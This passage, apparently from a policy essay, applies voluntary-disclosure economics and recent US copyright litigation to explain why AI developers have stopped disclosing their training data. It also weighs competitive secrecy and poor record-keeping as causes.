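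HMOs are also the closest parallel to AI developers that once published their datasets and then stopped. McCormick, Himmelstein and colleagues (2002), in *Relationships Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMO’s Subsequent Public Disclosure*, followed 329 plans that published their quality scores in 1997. The next year, 161 of them (49%) stopped publishing. The odds of stopping were 3.6 times as high for plans in the bottom third for quality as for plans in the top third. Among plans that published in 1998, 23% stopped the following year and the odds ratio was 5.7, with a wide margin of error. Just over half of the plans that stopped publishing still submitted their scores privately.

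According to the theory, this strategy should have backfired. Buyers might excuse a firm that has never disclosed, since it may not have the information. But they should be especially suspicious when a firm stops publishing its scores, because it clearly knows how to measure them. McCormick and colleagues suspect that withdrawing carried little stigma, and they note that patients seldom used the scores to choose a plan. Dranove and Jin cite an estimate that published ratings led 0.7% of federal retirees to change their choice of health plan. If published scores influence so few customers, a plan will not lose many by withholding its own.

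Outside AI, full unraveling is rare, but partial unraveling is common. Even hospitals and public schools, where the information matters a great deal, generally didn't publish death rates or test scores until somebody made them. This evidence would lead us to expect some AI developers to stay silent about their training data, but not so many of the most successful ones, because in most of these other markets being better made a firm more likely to disclose. Either the leading developers' training data is less impressive than their models, or disclosing it has a downside for them that a maker of low-fat salad dressing doesn't face.

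## When does the theory predict silence instead?

A firm with excellent training data will stay silent only if disclosure costs it something or if few buyers would respond. Other failures of the unraveling argument, such as buyers who trust silent firms too much, explain silence only among the worse half of firms, so they can't explain why a developer would hide good news. In most of these cases, finding the firm that earns exactly as much by staying silent as by disclosing shows which firms stay silent. This section continues to assume that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that buyers pay $1 per point.

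### A fixed cost

Suppose disclosure costs every firm the same amount, *c*, on each sale. A firm at the disclosure threshold *t* earns *t* − *c* if it discloses and *t*/2 if it stays silent, because buyers value silent firms at their average quality. These earnings are equal when *t* = 2*c*.

If disclosure costs $15, every firm with quality below 30 stays silent. A firm at exactly 30 would get $30 from buyers if it disclosed, but after the cost it would keep $15, the same amount buyers pay silent firms. If disclosure costs $50, even a firm with perfect quality gains nothing by disclosing, so every firm stays silent.

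Robert Verrecchia published a model of this kind in 1983. In *Essays on Disclosure* (2001), he considers proprietary cost, the loss a firm suffers because others use what it discloses, the most compelling example of a disclosure cost. The costs of audits and paperwork also fit the model. Documenting a dataset costs about the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so the cost per customer is much higher for a small developer.

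The range of quality matters as much as the cost. *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent* (Suijs, 1999) shows that when quality is evenly spread, a cost of half the range is enough to stop everyone from disclosing. If buyers believed that all training data fell between 40 and 60, a cost of $10 would be enough. Developers therefore have little reason to disclose when customers think they all scraped much the same web pages. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a much more general model, where greater uncertainty about quality leads to more disclosure.

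Since disclosure doesn't change the average price, firms as a group lose whatever they spend on it. If disclosure costs $15, 70% of firms pay for it, and the loss across the market averages $10.50 per sale. Kevin Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, points out that a firm in this position would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. AI developers would benefit from an industry-wide habit of silence for the same reason, even if some of them had good news.

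### Firms that may have nothing to disclose

Firms can also stay silent when disclosure is free. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their firms' future earnings. He argued that some firms don't have the information and can't prove that they don't, so a firm with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. An AI developer, for example, may not know who owns most of the pages in a web crawl.

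Suppose that 75% of firms know their quality and the rest don't. The threshold is then about 33. Out of 100 firms, 25 are uninformed, with an average quality of 50. Another 25, a third of the informed firms, have a quality below 33 and average about 17. Buyers can't tell the two groups apart, so they pay any silent firm about $33, the average of 50 and 17. A firm at the threshold would get the same amount by disclosing. In total, 50 firms stay silent, and 25 of them had nothing they could disclose.

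Jung and Kwon developed this model in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988). If a share *u* of firms is uninformed, the threshold in the evenly spread case is 100√*u*/(1 + √*u*). It rises with *u* but never passes 50, because the silent firms as a group can't be better than average. A developer that knows its data is better than average will therefore disclose unless something else stops it.

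Bertomeu and colleagues show that the model also covers firms that have the information but can't release it. Mathematically, a firm with no information is the same as one that faces an infinite cost of disclosure. If contracts forbade a quarter of developers to describe their data, the other three-quarters would behave as in the example. Those with data below 33 would stay silent, because outsiders couldn't tell them from the developers bound by contracts. Lawsuits against a few developers could similarly make it easier for the rest to stay silent.

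When disclosure costs vary from firm to firm, a firm with mediocre news and a low cost may disclose while a better firm with a high cost stays silent. Bertomeu and colleagues applied their model to managers' forecasts of company earnings and found a lot of bad news among them. Varying costs allow for this, whereas a model in which every firm has the same fixed cost rules it out.

Missing information is a weak explanation for silence when a firm obviously has the facts. Smith gives the example of companies blacking out parts of contracts before filing them with the US securities regulator. The companies know what their contracts say, so a cost of disclosure is the more likely reason. Similarly, a developer that spent months filtering its data almost certainly knows its main sources, though it may not know who owns them.

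### Buyers who misread silence or disclosure

Trusting buyers have much the same effect as uninformed firms. In the earlier example, a quarter of buyers naively valued any silent firm at $50, and unraveling stopped at a quality of 20. If the share of naive buyers is *s*, a silent firm sells for 50*s* + (1 − *s*)*t*/2, where *t* is the quality below which firms stay silent. This threshold equals 100*s*/(1 + *s*), so it rises to 33 if half of buyers are naive and can't exceed 50.

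Sellers may also stay silent if too few customers can understand the information, as Fishman and Hagerty (2003) find in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers*. A law requiring disclosure then helps the customers who understand the information, makes no difference to the others, and harms the seller. The basic theory implied that such a law would waste money, so this exception is important for a subject as technical as training data.

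When few buyers understand disclosures, even a small cost of disclosing can keep many firms silent. In a simplified version, suppose that a share *m* of buyers can use a disclosure and the rest pay every firm the same price. Disclosing then raises a firm's price by only *m* times as much as it would if all buyers responded, so with a fixed cost *c* the threshold becomes 2*c*/*m*. The $15 cost that silenced firms below 30 silences firms below 60 if half of buyers respond, and all firms if only 30% do. If only 2% responded, a $1 cost would silence every firm.

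The same reasoning applies when buyers understand a disclosure but don't care about it. A developer with excellent data and only a mild worry about rivals or lawsuits might then still see no point in describing what it used.

### When disputed data drives the cost

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) suggests that fear of legal claims, especially over copyright, may discourage developers from disclosing their training data. If so, the cost of disclosure should depend on the data rather than being fixed, because a developer that used pirated books has much more to fear from naming its sources than one that licensed everything.

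Suppose quality means only legal cleanliness, so that 100 − *v* percent of the training data of a firm of quality *v* is legally disputed. Disclosure costs the firm *k* dollars per sale for each disputed percentage point, or *k*(100 − *v*) dollars per sale in total. At the threshold quality *t*, *t* − *k*(100 − *t*) equals *t*/2, which gives *t* = 100*k*/(0.5 + *k*).

If *k* is 0.5, firms below 50 stay silent. Raising *k* to 2 moves the threshold to 80, and raising it to 4.5 moves it to 90. The threshold never reaches 100, because a firm with perfectly clean data faces no legal risk from disclosing it. If legal risk is the only deterrent, the theory therefore predicts that the cleanest developers will still disclose their sources, however severe the lawsuits become.

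Every firm stays silent only if none has data clean enough to gain from disclosing. Suppose that *k* is 2 and that even the cleanest developer has a quality of 80, with a fifth of its data in dispute. If it disclosed, it would sell for $80 and lose $40, leaving $40. It would get the same $40 by staying silent, because that is the average of a range that now runs from 0 to 80, so no firm gains by disclosing. This could well describe an industry that trains on the open web, where nearly every page is under copyright, although how much of that data is in dispute depends on the courts.

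A new developer with perfectly clean data would disclose in this situation, but the others would have no reason to follow. Disclosure would be as expensive for them as before, and one newcomer would hardly change what buyers thought of the silent firms. Unraveling requires mostly small steps in data quality from one firm to the next, so a gap between the clean firms and the rest can stop it.

The calculation also assumes that buyers pay only for clean training data, when they mostly pay for good models, and disputed data may make a model better.

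### One disclosure, several audiences

Suppose a developer reveals that it trained its model on an enormous collection of recent books. Customers may be pleased, because the model probably knows more, but publishers may sue and competitors may look for the same books. The developer can't publish the fact to customers alone. Wan and colleagues describe a similar conflict over test results, in which companies publish capability scores because these help sales, whereas reporting risks could invite lawsuits.

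Alfred Wagenhofer modelled this problem in 1990. In his model, which Suijs sets out, an opponent takes an action that harms a firm if it believes the firm's value is above a certain level. The opponent could be a competitor that copies only the best data, or perhaps a rightsholder that sues only when the likely award justifies the legal fees.

Imagine that the opponent acts against any firm it believes to be at 70 or above, and that this costs the firm $50. In one stable outcome, these firms disclose and stay silent:

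| Quality | What the firm does | What it earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 | Stays silent | $40 |
| 40 to 70 | Discloses, and the opponent leaves it alone | $40 to $70 |
| 70 to 90 | Stays silent to avoid the opponent | $40 |
| 90 to 100 | Discloses and accepts the $50 loss | $40 to $50 |

The silent firms have an average quality of 40, so buyers pay them $40 and the opponent does nothing. A firm of quality 80 would have only $30 left after disclosing, so it prefers to stay silent along with the bad firms. It needs the bad firms to be silent too, because otherwise the opponent would know that every silent firm was worth attacking. A third of the silent firms are better than three-quarters of the firms that disclose, so a customer who assumed that silent developers had poor data would often be wrong.

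Full disclosure is also possible. If everyone expected it, buyers would treat a silent firm as worthless, so every firm would disclose. Wagenhofer showed that in his model full disclosure is always a stable outcome and complete silence never is.

Suijs found that adding even a small fixed cost reverses this, making full disclosure impossible and complete silence possible. Suppose disclosure costs $10, and the opponent acts at 55 or above and takes $40. The cost alone would silence only firms below 20, and the opponent alone could never silence every firm, but together they can. If every firm stays silent, buyers pay $50 for each. A firm just below 55 could disclose without attracting the opponent, but it would have less than $45 left after the cost. Even a perfect firm would have only $50 left after disclosing. So reporting costs and fear of rivals might together explain developers' silence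 even if each looks too weak to do so alone.

Buyers' expectations can matter as much as the costs of disclosure. Suppose disclosure lets rivals take a fixed share of the value of a firm's quality, since better data is more worth copying. If that share is below half, every firm in the simple market discloses. Above half, there are two stable outcomes. Every firm discloses if buyers assume the worst about silent firms, and no firm does if buyers think silence is normal and pay silent firms $50. Firms can credibly persuade buyers to take the more generous view, which Bertomeu and colleagues give as a reason to expect the silent outcome. An industry could then move from openness to silence even if its costs stayed the same.

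Competition can also favour disclosure. Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton (1990) modelled an established firm that wants to keep out a newcomer. As Smith summarises their results, the firm discloses if the newcomer will probably enter anyway, because entry is cheap or the market already looks attractive. It may stay silent if entry is expensive or the market looks poor, since good news could then persuade the newcomer to enter. On this account, fear of new entrants is a poor reason for secrecy in a market that already looks lucrative. But AI developers may worry less about new entrants than about existing rivals copying their methods.

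Smith also stresses that a firm has another reason to disclose good news when it is bad news for rivals. By this logic, a developer should announce an exclusive contract with a newspaper archive but keep quiet about a filtering method that anyone could copy. It also has little reason to hide what its rivals already know. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that developers can publish such information with little or no harm to their competitive position.

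The models of competition are less reliable than the simpler ones because, as Verrecchia warns, their results are very sensitive to the assumptions. For example, some researchers found that more competition encourages disclosure when the threat comes from new entrants, while others found that it discourages disclosure when the rivals are already producing. In one of Verrecchia's own examples, a firm discloses everything to its only rival, although it would have preferred to commit to silence beforehand.

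### How to tell the explanations apart

The most useful evidence concerns facts that matter to one audience but not another. A developer that feared only rightsholders could safely publish the percentages in its data mix while hiding the names of books and websites. A developer that feared only rivals might hide the percentages but name its sources, at least the well-known public ones. A developer that saw no demand for the information would have no particular reason to hide either, and might publish whatever was easiest.

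Timing should also help distinguish the two motives. Verrecchia's 1983 paper suggested that proprietary costs fade with time, so a firm may delay disclosure instead of withholding it permanently. A developer protecting its training recipe should therefore be more willing to disclose the data behind a model it has since replaced twice. If the developer fears copyright claims, that reason for silence should last as long as someone can still sue.

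The table shows the pattern each explanation would produce on its own. The explanations can combine, so a developer may fit more than one row.

| Explanation | Who stays silent | Which facts they withhold | When disclosure should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal exposure | Developers with a lot of disputed data, or nearly everyone if nobody's data is clean | Names of works, datasets and websites, and how the developer obtained them | After court rulings, settlements or new laws change what a developer risks by disclosing |
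| Secrecy | Developers whose methods are most worth copying | Proportions, filters, recipes for synthetic data, and suppliers that rivals could also use | As methods age or rivals work them out |
| Poor records | Developers that never recorded the information, and some with bad news that hide among them | Facts that are hard to reconstruct, such as who owns each work | With new models, once developers keep records from the start; old models stay undocumented |
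| Weak demand | Most developers, except those whose customers insist on the information | Anything that buyers ignore or can't interpret, whether or not it is sensitive | When large customers start asking, or when disclosures become easier to understand and compare |

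## How do copyright suits and other legal claims affect disclosure?

Developers have good reason to fear that plaintiffs will use what they publish about training data against them. Meta named the source of its books in February 2023, and by July three authors had used that information to sue it. Anthropic, which had downloaded millions of books from pirate sites, later agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion. The threat of such claims explains fairly well why developers hide where their data came from. It doesn't explain why some also hide facts that wouldn't help a copyright claim. Disclosure had also fallen sharply before most of the suits began.

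### From a dataset's name to a complaint

Books3 was a free dataset of 196,640 books, many of them still under copyright. The programmer Shawn Presser assembled it in 2020 from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, then included it in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text for training language models.

Meta's researchers took Books3 from the Pile. In *LLaMA* (2023), they reported that Books3 and Project Gutenberg, an archive of out-of-copyright books, together supplied 4.5% of the training mix. They described the Pile as publicly available and did not mention Bibliotik.

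The comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelists Richard Kadrey and Christopher Golden sued Meta on 7 July 2023. In Kadrey, Silverman and Golden's *Complaint* (2023), their lawyers got from Meta's paper to their clients' books in four steps:

1. Meta's paper named Books3 as a source.
2. EleutherAI's 2020 paper on the Pile explained that Books3 came from a copy of Bibliotik.
3. Presser had stated publicly that Books3 was "all of Bibliotik" and how many books it held.
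4. Anyone could download Books3, so the lawyers could look for their clients' titles. They attached a list of the ones they found.

The name helped the authors' case far more than the percentage did. If Meta had published the same table with only the word "books", they would have had much less evidence for their suit. The name also exposed Meta to claims beyond the three authors' own, because they sued on behalf of everyone in the United States whose copyrighted work had been used to train LLaMA. Another group used the same passage from the Pile paper in a New York suit that October.

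The authors who sued Meta made six claims, some of them ambitious, such as the claim that all of LLaMA's output infringed their copyright. Meta asked the court to dismiss every claim except the one about training on their books, according to *Kadrey v. Meta*, a summary by Knowing Machines, a research project on training data. Meta itself had published the most important evidence for that remaining claim.

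Authors who don't know what a developer trained on are in a weaker position, because US courts generally expect plaintiffs to describe a plausible case before they can demand the other side's documents. Morgante (2025), in *Hidden Details of AI Training Data Set Creates Dilemma*, reports that a federal judge dismissed a group of authors' direct infringement claim in late August 2025, and presents the ruling as an example of how secrecy about datasets can defeat such claims.

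A suit against an AI developer can fail without showing that secrecy works. Programmers who accused OpenAI and Microsoft of taking their code from GitHub lost at the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, the court ruled against them because they hadn't made clear that they wanted to pursue a theory about what went into the AI. That was a problem with how they argued the case, so a better description of the training data might not have changed the result.

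Secrecy does not reliably prevent a suit either. Silverman and her co-plaintiffs sued OpenAI at the same time as Meta, although OpenAI had never explained what was in Books1 and Books2. Vague disclosure makes it harder for authors to sue and to win, but those with enough money and a strong suspicion can still try.

### What a lawsuit can cost

US copyright owners who registered their work in time can ask for statutory damages without proving that they lost money. The Copyright Act sets these damages at $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A developer that copies a whole library could therefore owe a very large sum even if no author lost sales.

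In the largest test so far, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued in 2024 over pirated books that Anthropic had used to train Claude. The two sides settled for $1.5 billion in 2025, before a trial on damages, and a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The Associated Press reports in *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) that the settlement covers more than 482,000 books and pays about $3,000 for each. Subtracting the lawyers' fees of $101 million leaves about $2,900 per book.

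| Outcome | Per book | For 482,000 books |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest ordinary statutory damages | $750 | $0.4 billion |
| The settlement | About $3,100 | $1.5 billion |
| Highest damages without wilful infringement | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Highest damages for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $72.3 billion |

Anthropic paid about four times the statutory minimum per book and 2% of the maximum. Reuters reported in *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) that damages at trial could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars. The table shows that damages that high would have required far more books than the settlement covered. Some authors objected that the settlement was too small, but the judge thought they were unrealistic about the risks of a trial. Authors or publishers had claimed payment for 91% of the books.

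In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, so Anthropic's later payment was not for the training itself. Quartz reported that he called the training "quintessentially transformative" and compared it to teaching schoolchildren to write well. But he also found that Anthropic had infringed copyright by saving more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library", which it would not necessarily use for training.

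Under this ruling, a developer that trained on a novel might owe nothing if it had bought a copy, but could owe up to $150,000 if it had kept a copy from a pirate site. So revealing how it got its books is riskier for a developer than admitting that it used them. Naming a dataset like Books3 is particularly risky because it identifies a pirate site as the source.

The ruling should also make developers more willing to describe data they obtained lawfully. Anthropic's EU summary for Claude Opus 5 fits this prediction. It mentions physical texts the company acquired, though it doesn't list them.

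### Where the US cases stand

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in the authors' suit against Meta. According to PayAuthors, in *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he found Meta's use of the books highly transformative, so the authors needed to win decisively on harm to the market for their work, and they had no evidence of it. Meta's disclosure had by then led to two years of litigation, but Meta won on the central question.

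Other developers can't rely on that result, because the ruling covered only thirteen authors and Chhabria wrote that training would fail the fair-use test "in many circumstances", especially where AI-written work might flood the market. The authors want to appeal, but the judge decided in July 2026 that they must wait until the question can be appealed together with other cases (Law360, *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*).

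The first US appeals ruling on AI training went against the developer. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had used summaries of legal points from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service to train a competing legal search engine. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the court looked mainly at the product's purpose. Both services were meant to help people find relevant law, so the court found Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best". Ross also wanted to replace Westlaw, which weighed against it when the court considered market harm.

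The decision is weaker evidence about chatbots because Ross's system only returned passages from court opinions. The judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Lawyers still expect its reasoning to appear in the pending suits against chatbot developers.

The Ross case also shows how damaging the cost of a lawsuit can be. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed its platform in 2021 because of the cost of litigation, according to *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (Claims Journal, 2026). The appeals ruling came five years later, too late to affect Ross's business. A small developer could therefore have good reason to stay silent about its training data even if its lawyers were confident of winning.

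The biggest undecided case combines about a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of the Authors Guild and *The New York Times*. In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan to decide without a trial whether the training was fair use. Stein allowed 56 outside briefs (Hendrix 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The US Justice Department sided with the developers, telling the judge that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose them to broad liability (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). In November the parties were still waiting for a decision.

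More money is at stake than in the Anthropic case. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports the publishers' claim that 10.8 million works are at issue. If the publishers won and every work qualified, the minimum of $750 per work would total $8.1 billion.

Many other cases continue. Some authors and publishers opted out of the Anthropic settlement and are suing separately. Music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics, and Disney and Universal are suing Midjourney over images of their characters. Some rightsholders have also made deals with developers. For example, Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and let it use Disney characters in its video generator. A developer can safely name a source it has licensed, but the licence doesn't make it safer to describe the much larger amount of material it took from the web without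 one.

No US appeals court has yet decided whether training a generative model on copyrighted work is fair use. Until one does, a developer that names its sources can't know whether it is supplying evidence of infringement.

### Legal claims that fair use doesn't settle

Even if a developer wins on fair use, disclosing its training data could still expose it to breach-of-contract suits from website owners. In June 2025, Reddit sued Anthropic in a California court, alleging that it had scraped Reddit's site in breach of the user agreement. A copyright claim would have been harder for Reddit to bring, because users generally own the copyright in their posts.

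In its suit against Anthropic, Reddit also cited a 2021 paper in which Anthropic researchers had listed the Reddit forums with the best text for training. As with Books3, researchers had published a useful technical detail and a plaintiff later cited it. Fair use is a defence to copyright claims but not to contract claims like Reddit's, though a developer can argue that federal copyright law overrides a contract claim that is really about copying. If a developer published a list of the domains it had crawled, the owner of any site on the list would have reason to look into a similar claim.

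Privacy law gives developers more mixed incentives than copyright law, where silence can help them avoid claims. The EU's data protection rules cover personal data even if it comes from public web pages, so a detailed list of sources could help people to complain. But the rules also require a company to tell people how it uses their data, so silence may be part of a violation. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and hadn't informed the people concerned.

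Some training data is illegal to possess. LAION-5B, which the German nonprofit LAION released in 2022, was a public list of links to more than five billion images, with their captions. Stability AI and others used parts of it to train popular image generators. In 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found that its links led to more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse. They narrowed the search using the dataset's ratings of how likely each image was to be unsafe, then compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse material. LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version the next year.

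The researchers couldn't have run the same check on a private collection without the owner's help, so outsiders don't know whether LAION's data was unusually bad. The discovery gives companies a reason not to open their own datasets, because LAION took most of the blame for material that came from the open web.

### What silence is worth in court

Silence about training data helps a developer most before a lawsuit is under way. After that, US courts can order each side to hand over documents in a process called discovery, and plaintiffs may learn far more than any developer would have published.

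In 2023, the authors suing Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* knew little about its training data beyond its use of Books3. By the time of the 2025 ruling, the record also showed that Meta had downloaded books from pirate libraries over a file-sharing network, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. The record showed that Meta had also tried to license books from publishers, but gave up because this was harder than it had expected. The case came to cover several versions of Llama, so Meta's later models ended up in court even though it had stopped naming its datasets.

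The evidence against Ross also came from its training data. Ross's contractors had written about 25,000 training memos, many with questions based on Westlaw's summaries. Ross's expert picked out 2,830 questions that closely followed Westlaw's wording, and the trial judge found undeniable copying in 2,243 of them. By the time of the appeal, Ross no longer disputed that it was responsible for its contractors' copying.

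Discovery has limits. In August 2024, a judge barred the authors who were suing Meta from using a former researcher's messages on the chat service Discord, because the messages concerned legal advice (Law360). Courts can also let lawyers inspect a dataset while keeping it from everyone else, so a novelist who isn't part of the case may not find out whether it includes her book.

Withholding details of training data can prolong a developer's legal risk. US copyright owners have three years to sue, and most appeals courts count that period from when the owner discovered the infringement or should have done so. Naming a dataset may therefore start the period for many owners at once. If the developer hides the dataset, it might still face new claims long after retiring the model.

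Even so, developers probably gain a lot by not disclosing their training data. Few authors can afford to sue on suspicion alone, and most will never find out whether a model was trained on their work. Developers that large publishers have already sued, such as OpenAI, have the least to gain.

### Did lawsuits cause the fall in disclosure?

If lawsuits caused the fall, disclosure should have dropped after they began. The order of events only partly fits.

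| Date | What developers disclosed | Who sued |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | OpenAI gives percentages for GPT-3's datasets but doesn't identify the books | Thomson Reuters sues Ross |
| November 2022 | | Programmers sue GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI |
| January and February 2023 | Meta names Books3 | Artists and Getty Images sue Stability AI |
| March 2023 | OpenAI names no datasets for GPT-4 | |
| May 2023 | Google drops its percentages for PaLM 2 | |
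| July 2023 | Meta stops listing its sources for Llama 2 | Authors sue Meta |
| September to December 2023 | | The Authors Guild and *The New York Times* sue OpenAI |

OpenAI and Google were already disclosing less about their training data before the main lawsuits over books and news. Meta is the best candidate for a developer that cut back because of a lawsuit, since it released Llama 2 only 11 days after Kadrey and his co-plaintiffs sued. But that left very little time to change a policy, and Meta's researchers had presumably written most of the Llama 2 paper by then. The alternative explanation is that developers became secretive for other reasons, such as competition, and the lawsuits came later.

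However, the timing doesn't rule out fear of future lawsuits. People had already filed a few suits over generative AI when OpenAI released GPT-4, and the lawyers behind the July suits told Fortune (2023) that authors had been contacting them since March. A careful legal department could have seen the risk before a complaint arrived.

Legal caution may have started even earlier. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper gave exact percentages for its training data mix but was vague about the books, as you would expect from a developer that feared copyright owners more than competitors. Meta's documentation for Llama 3 has a similar pattern. Neither company has given legal risk as its reason, and there are innocent explanations, such as researchers not thinking anyone would care about the books.

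If legal risk discourages disclosure, developers whose data carries less of that risk should also disclose more, and some do. The StarCoder group, which stood out in the 2024 Transparency Index for its openness about copyright, trained on code with permissive licences and let programmers remove their work. Midjourney, which Disney and Universal are suing, scored 14 out of 100 in the 2025 index, one of the two lowest scores.

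These examples are suggestive but too few to establish a pattern, and the Index doesn't measure how legally clean each company's data is. IBM, the top scorer in 2025, named its licensed sources, but it sells mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues found that such companies are considerably more open. They conclude that scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency, rather than industry-wide pressures.

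Some developers also disclose disputed data. Ai2, a nonprofit, publishes everything used to build Olmo 3, including a vast number of copyrighted web pages. *YuLan* (2024), which describes an open-source model from China's Renmin University, lists Books3 among the model's training sources, even though authors had sued Meta over that dataset a year earlier. A nonprofit and a university are less attractive targets for a lawsuit than Meta, and a Chinese university is further from the reach of American courts, so these examples don't refute the legal explanation. But they show that training on copyrighted work doesn't always stop a developer from disclosing its data.

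Another test is whether disclosure recovered after the courts reduced the risk. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use in the cases before them, yet Anthropic's system cards were no more specific about training data in 2026. This is only weak evidence against the legal explanation, because appeals courts could still reject both judges' reasoning. A clear win for OpenAI on appeal would be a much better test.

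The legal explanation is weakest for withheld information that has nothing to do with copyright, such as the proportions of GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI did not disclose, and the details about computing that OpenAI and AI21 Labs stopped publishing. An author suing over a pirated novel would gain almost nothing from this information, but it might be very useful to a competitor estimating the cost of building a similar model.

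## Does secrecy, reporting cost or poor record-keeping explain the silence?

Competitive secrecy is a good explanation for why developers hide how they filter and mix their training data, because experiments show that better choices here can improve a model as much as several times the computing power would. It doesn't explain well why they hide public sources such as Common Crawl, which every rival knows about. Poor records probably explain why many developers can't say which licences cover their data, but not why they keep quiet about their main sources. The cost of writing a report is too small to matter much to a large company.

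### The reasons developers give

In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding details of the model's size and hardware as well as its dataset. In interviews the week the report came out, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said competition mattered more. Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, reports that OpenAI didn't want commercial rivals to replicate GPT-4 quickly. In *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, Sutskever told Vincent that safety was "not yet as salient a reason".

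Vincent also asked whether legal liability was a reason. Sutskever replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when Vincent asked if OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data. A company that feared lawsuits would be unlikely to say so to a reporter, so these statements can't rule out the legal explanation. But the comparison with parameters is a fair point, because a parameter count would not help an author sue for copyright infringement.

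The competitive argument was less convincing in 2024, when Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that the video generator Sora was trained on publicly available data but would not say whether that included YouTube videos, according to Axios' *For AI firms, anything "public" is fair game*. Rivals would have learned little from the answer, because they already knew about YouTube, and one of them, Google, owns it. But the answer would have been useful to YouTube, whose chief executive said that training Sora on its videos would be a "clear violation" of its terms of service.

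More recent evidence suggests that the fear of rivals is genuine. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators of their models can publish. They worry that the findings could reveal trade secrets, and that evaluators working inside one company could take information to another. Fear of copyright suits is a poor explanation here, because copyright owners would have little use for most of what these evaluators see. But one person told Reuters that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information about a model's risks. The companies could therefore also use trade secrecy as a reason to withhold findings that are merely embarrassing.

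Trade secret law gives developers another reason to disclose little. AI companies increasingly sue competitors and former employees over trade secrets, partly because other intellectual property rights protect AI technology poorly, as lawyers explain in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. A company that publishes a method permanently loses trade secret protection for it, so a cautious lawyer would advise silence about anything that might be valuable. xAI has used trade secret claims to challenge California's disclosure law in court.

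### What rivals already know

Leading developers all pre-train on more or less the same public material, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025). If so, their lists of the most-crawled domains would be nearly identical, and publishing them would reveal no meaningful secrets. Open Future suspects developers are reluctant to admit this.

The argument is plausible, but Open Future offers no data for it, and the developers concerned have published too little for anyone to check. Ai2 says that Olmo 3's pre-training data comes largely from the same types of source as other open recipes use. This supports the argument only weakly, because open projects mostly have to rely on public data, whereas OpenAI and Google can also use licensed archives and their own users' data.

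Some private data is safe to disclose because rivals can't copy it. OpenAI's Ryan Lowe told Kahn that feedback from ChatGPT users had helped improve GPT-4. A competitor that learned this would still have needed millions of its own users to collect similar feedback.

The usual reply to Open Future is that the secret is what a developer selects from the public material. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) says that companies often treat their selection methods as trade secrets. If that's right, two developers could publish the same list of domains and still have very different data.

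### How much selection is worth

The best evidence comes from experiments that train identical models on different data. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) started from 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text, kept the training recipe fixed, and ran 416 experiments with different training sets and model sizes. Penedo and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face used a similar approach to build FineWeb, a public dataset, and then used a classifier to pick out its most educational pages. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) instead varied the proportions of subjects and sources.

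Three other studies try to improve on the best public datasets. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) tests whether it helps to have a model rephrase web pages before training. *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) describes an AI system that designs its own cleaning rules, and *Edu-QuRating* (2026) presents a more elaborate educational filter.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Result |
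|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Worse and better versions of a quality filter | 35% and 44% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge |
| Penedo and colleagues | All of FineWeb and its educational pages | 46% and 57% on ARC, a science test; 33% and 37% on MMLU |
| Chen and colleagues | Sources in proportion to their size and in an optimised mix | About 12% better on average; same performance in a third of the training steps |
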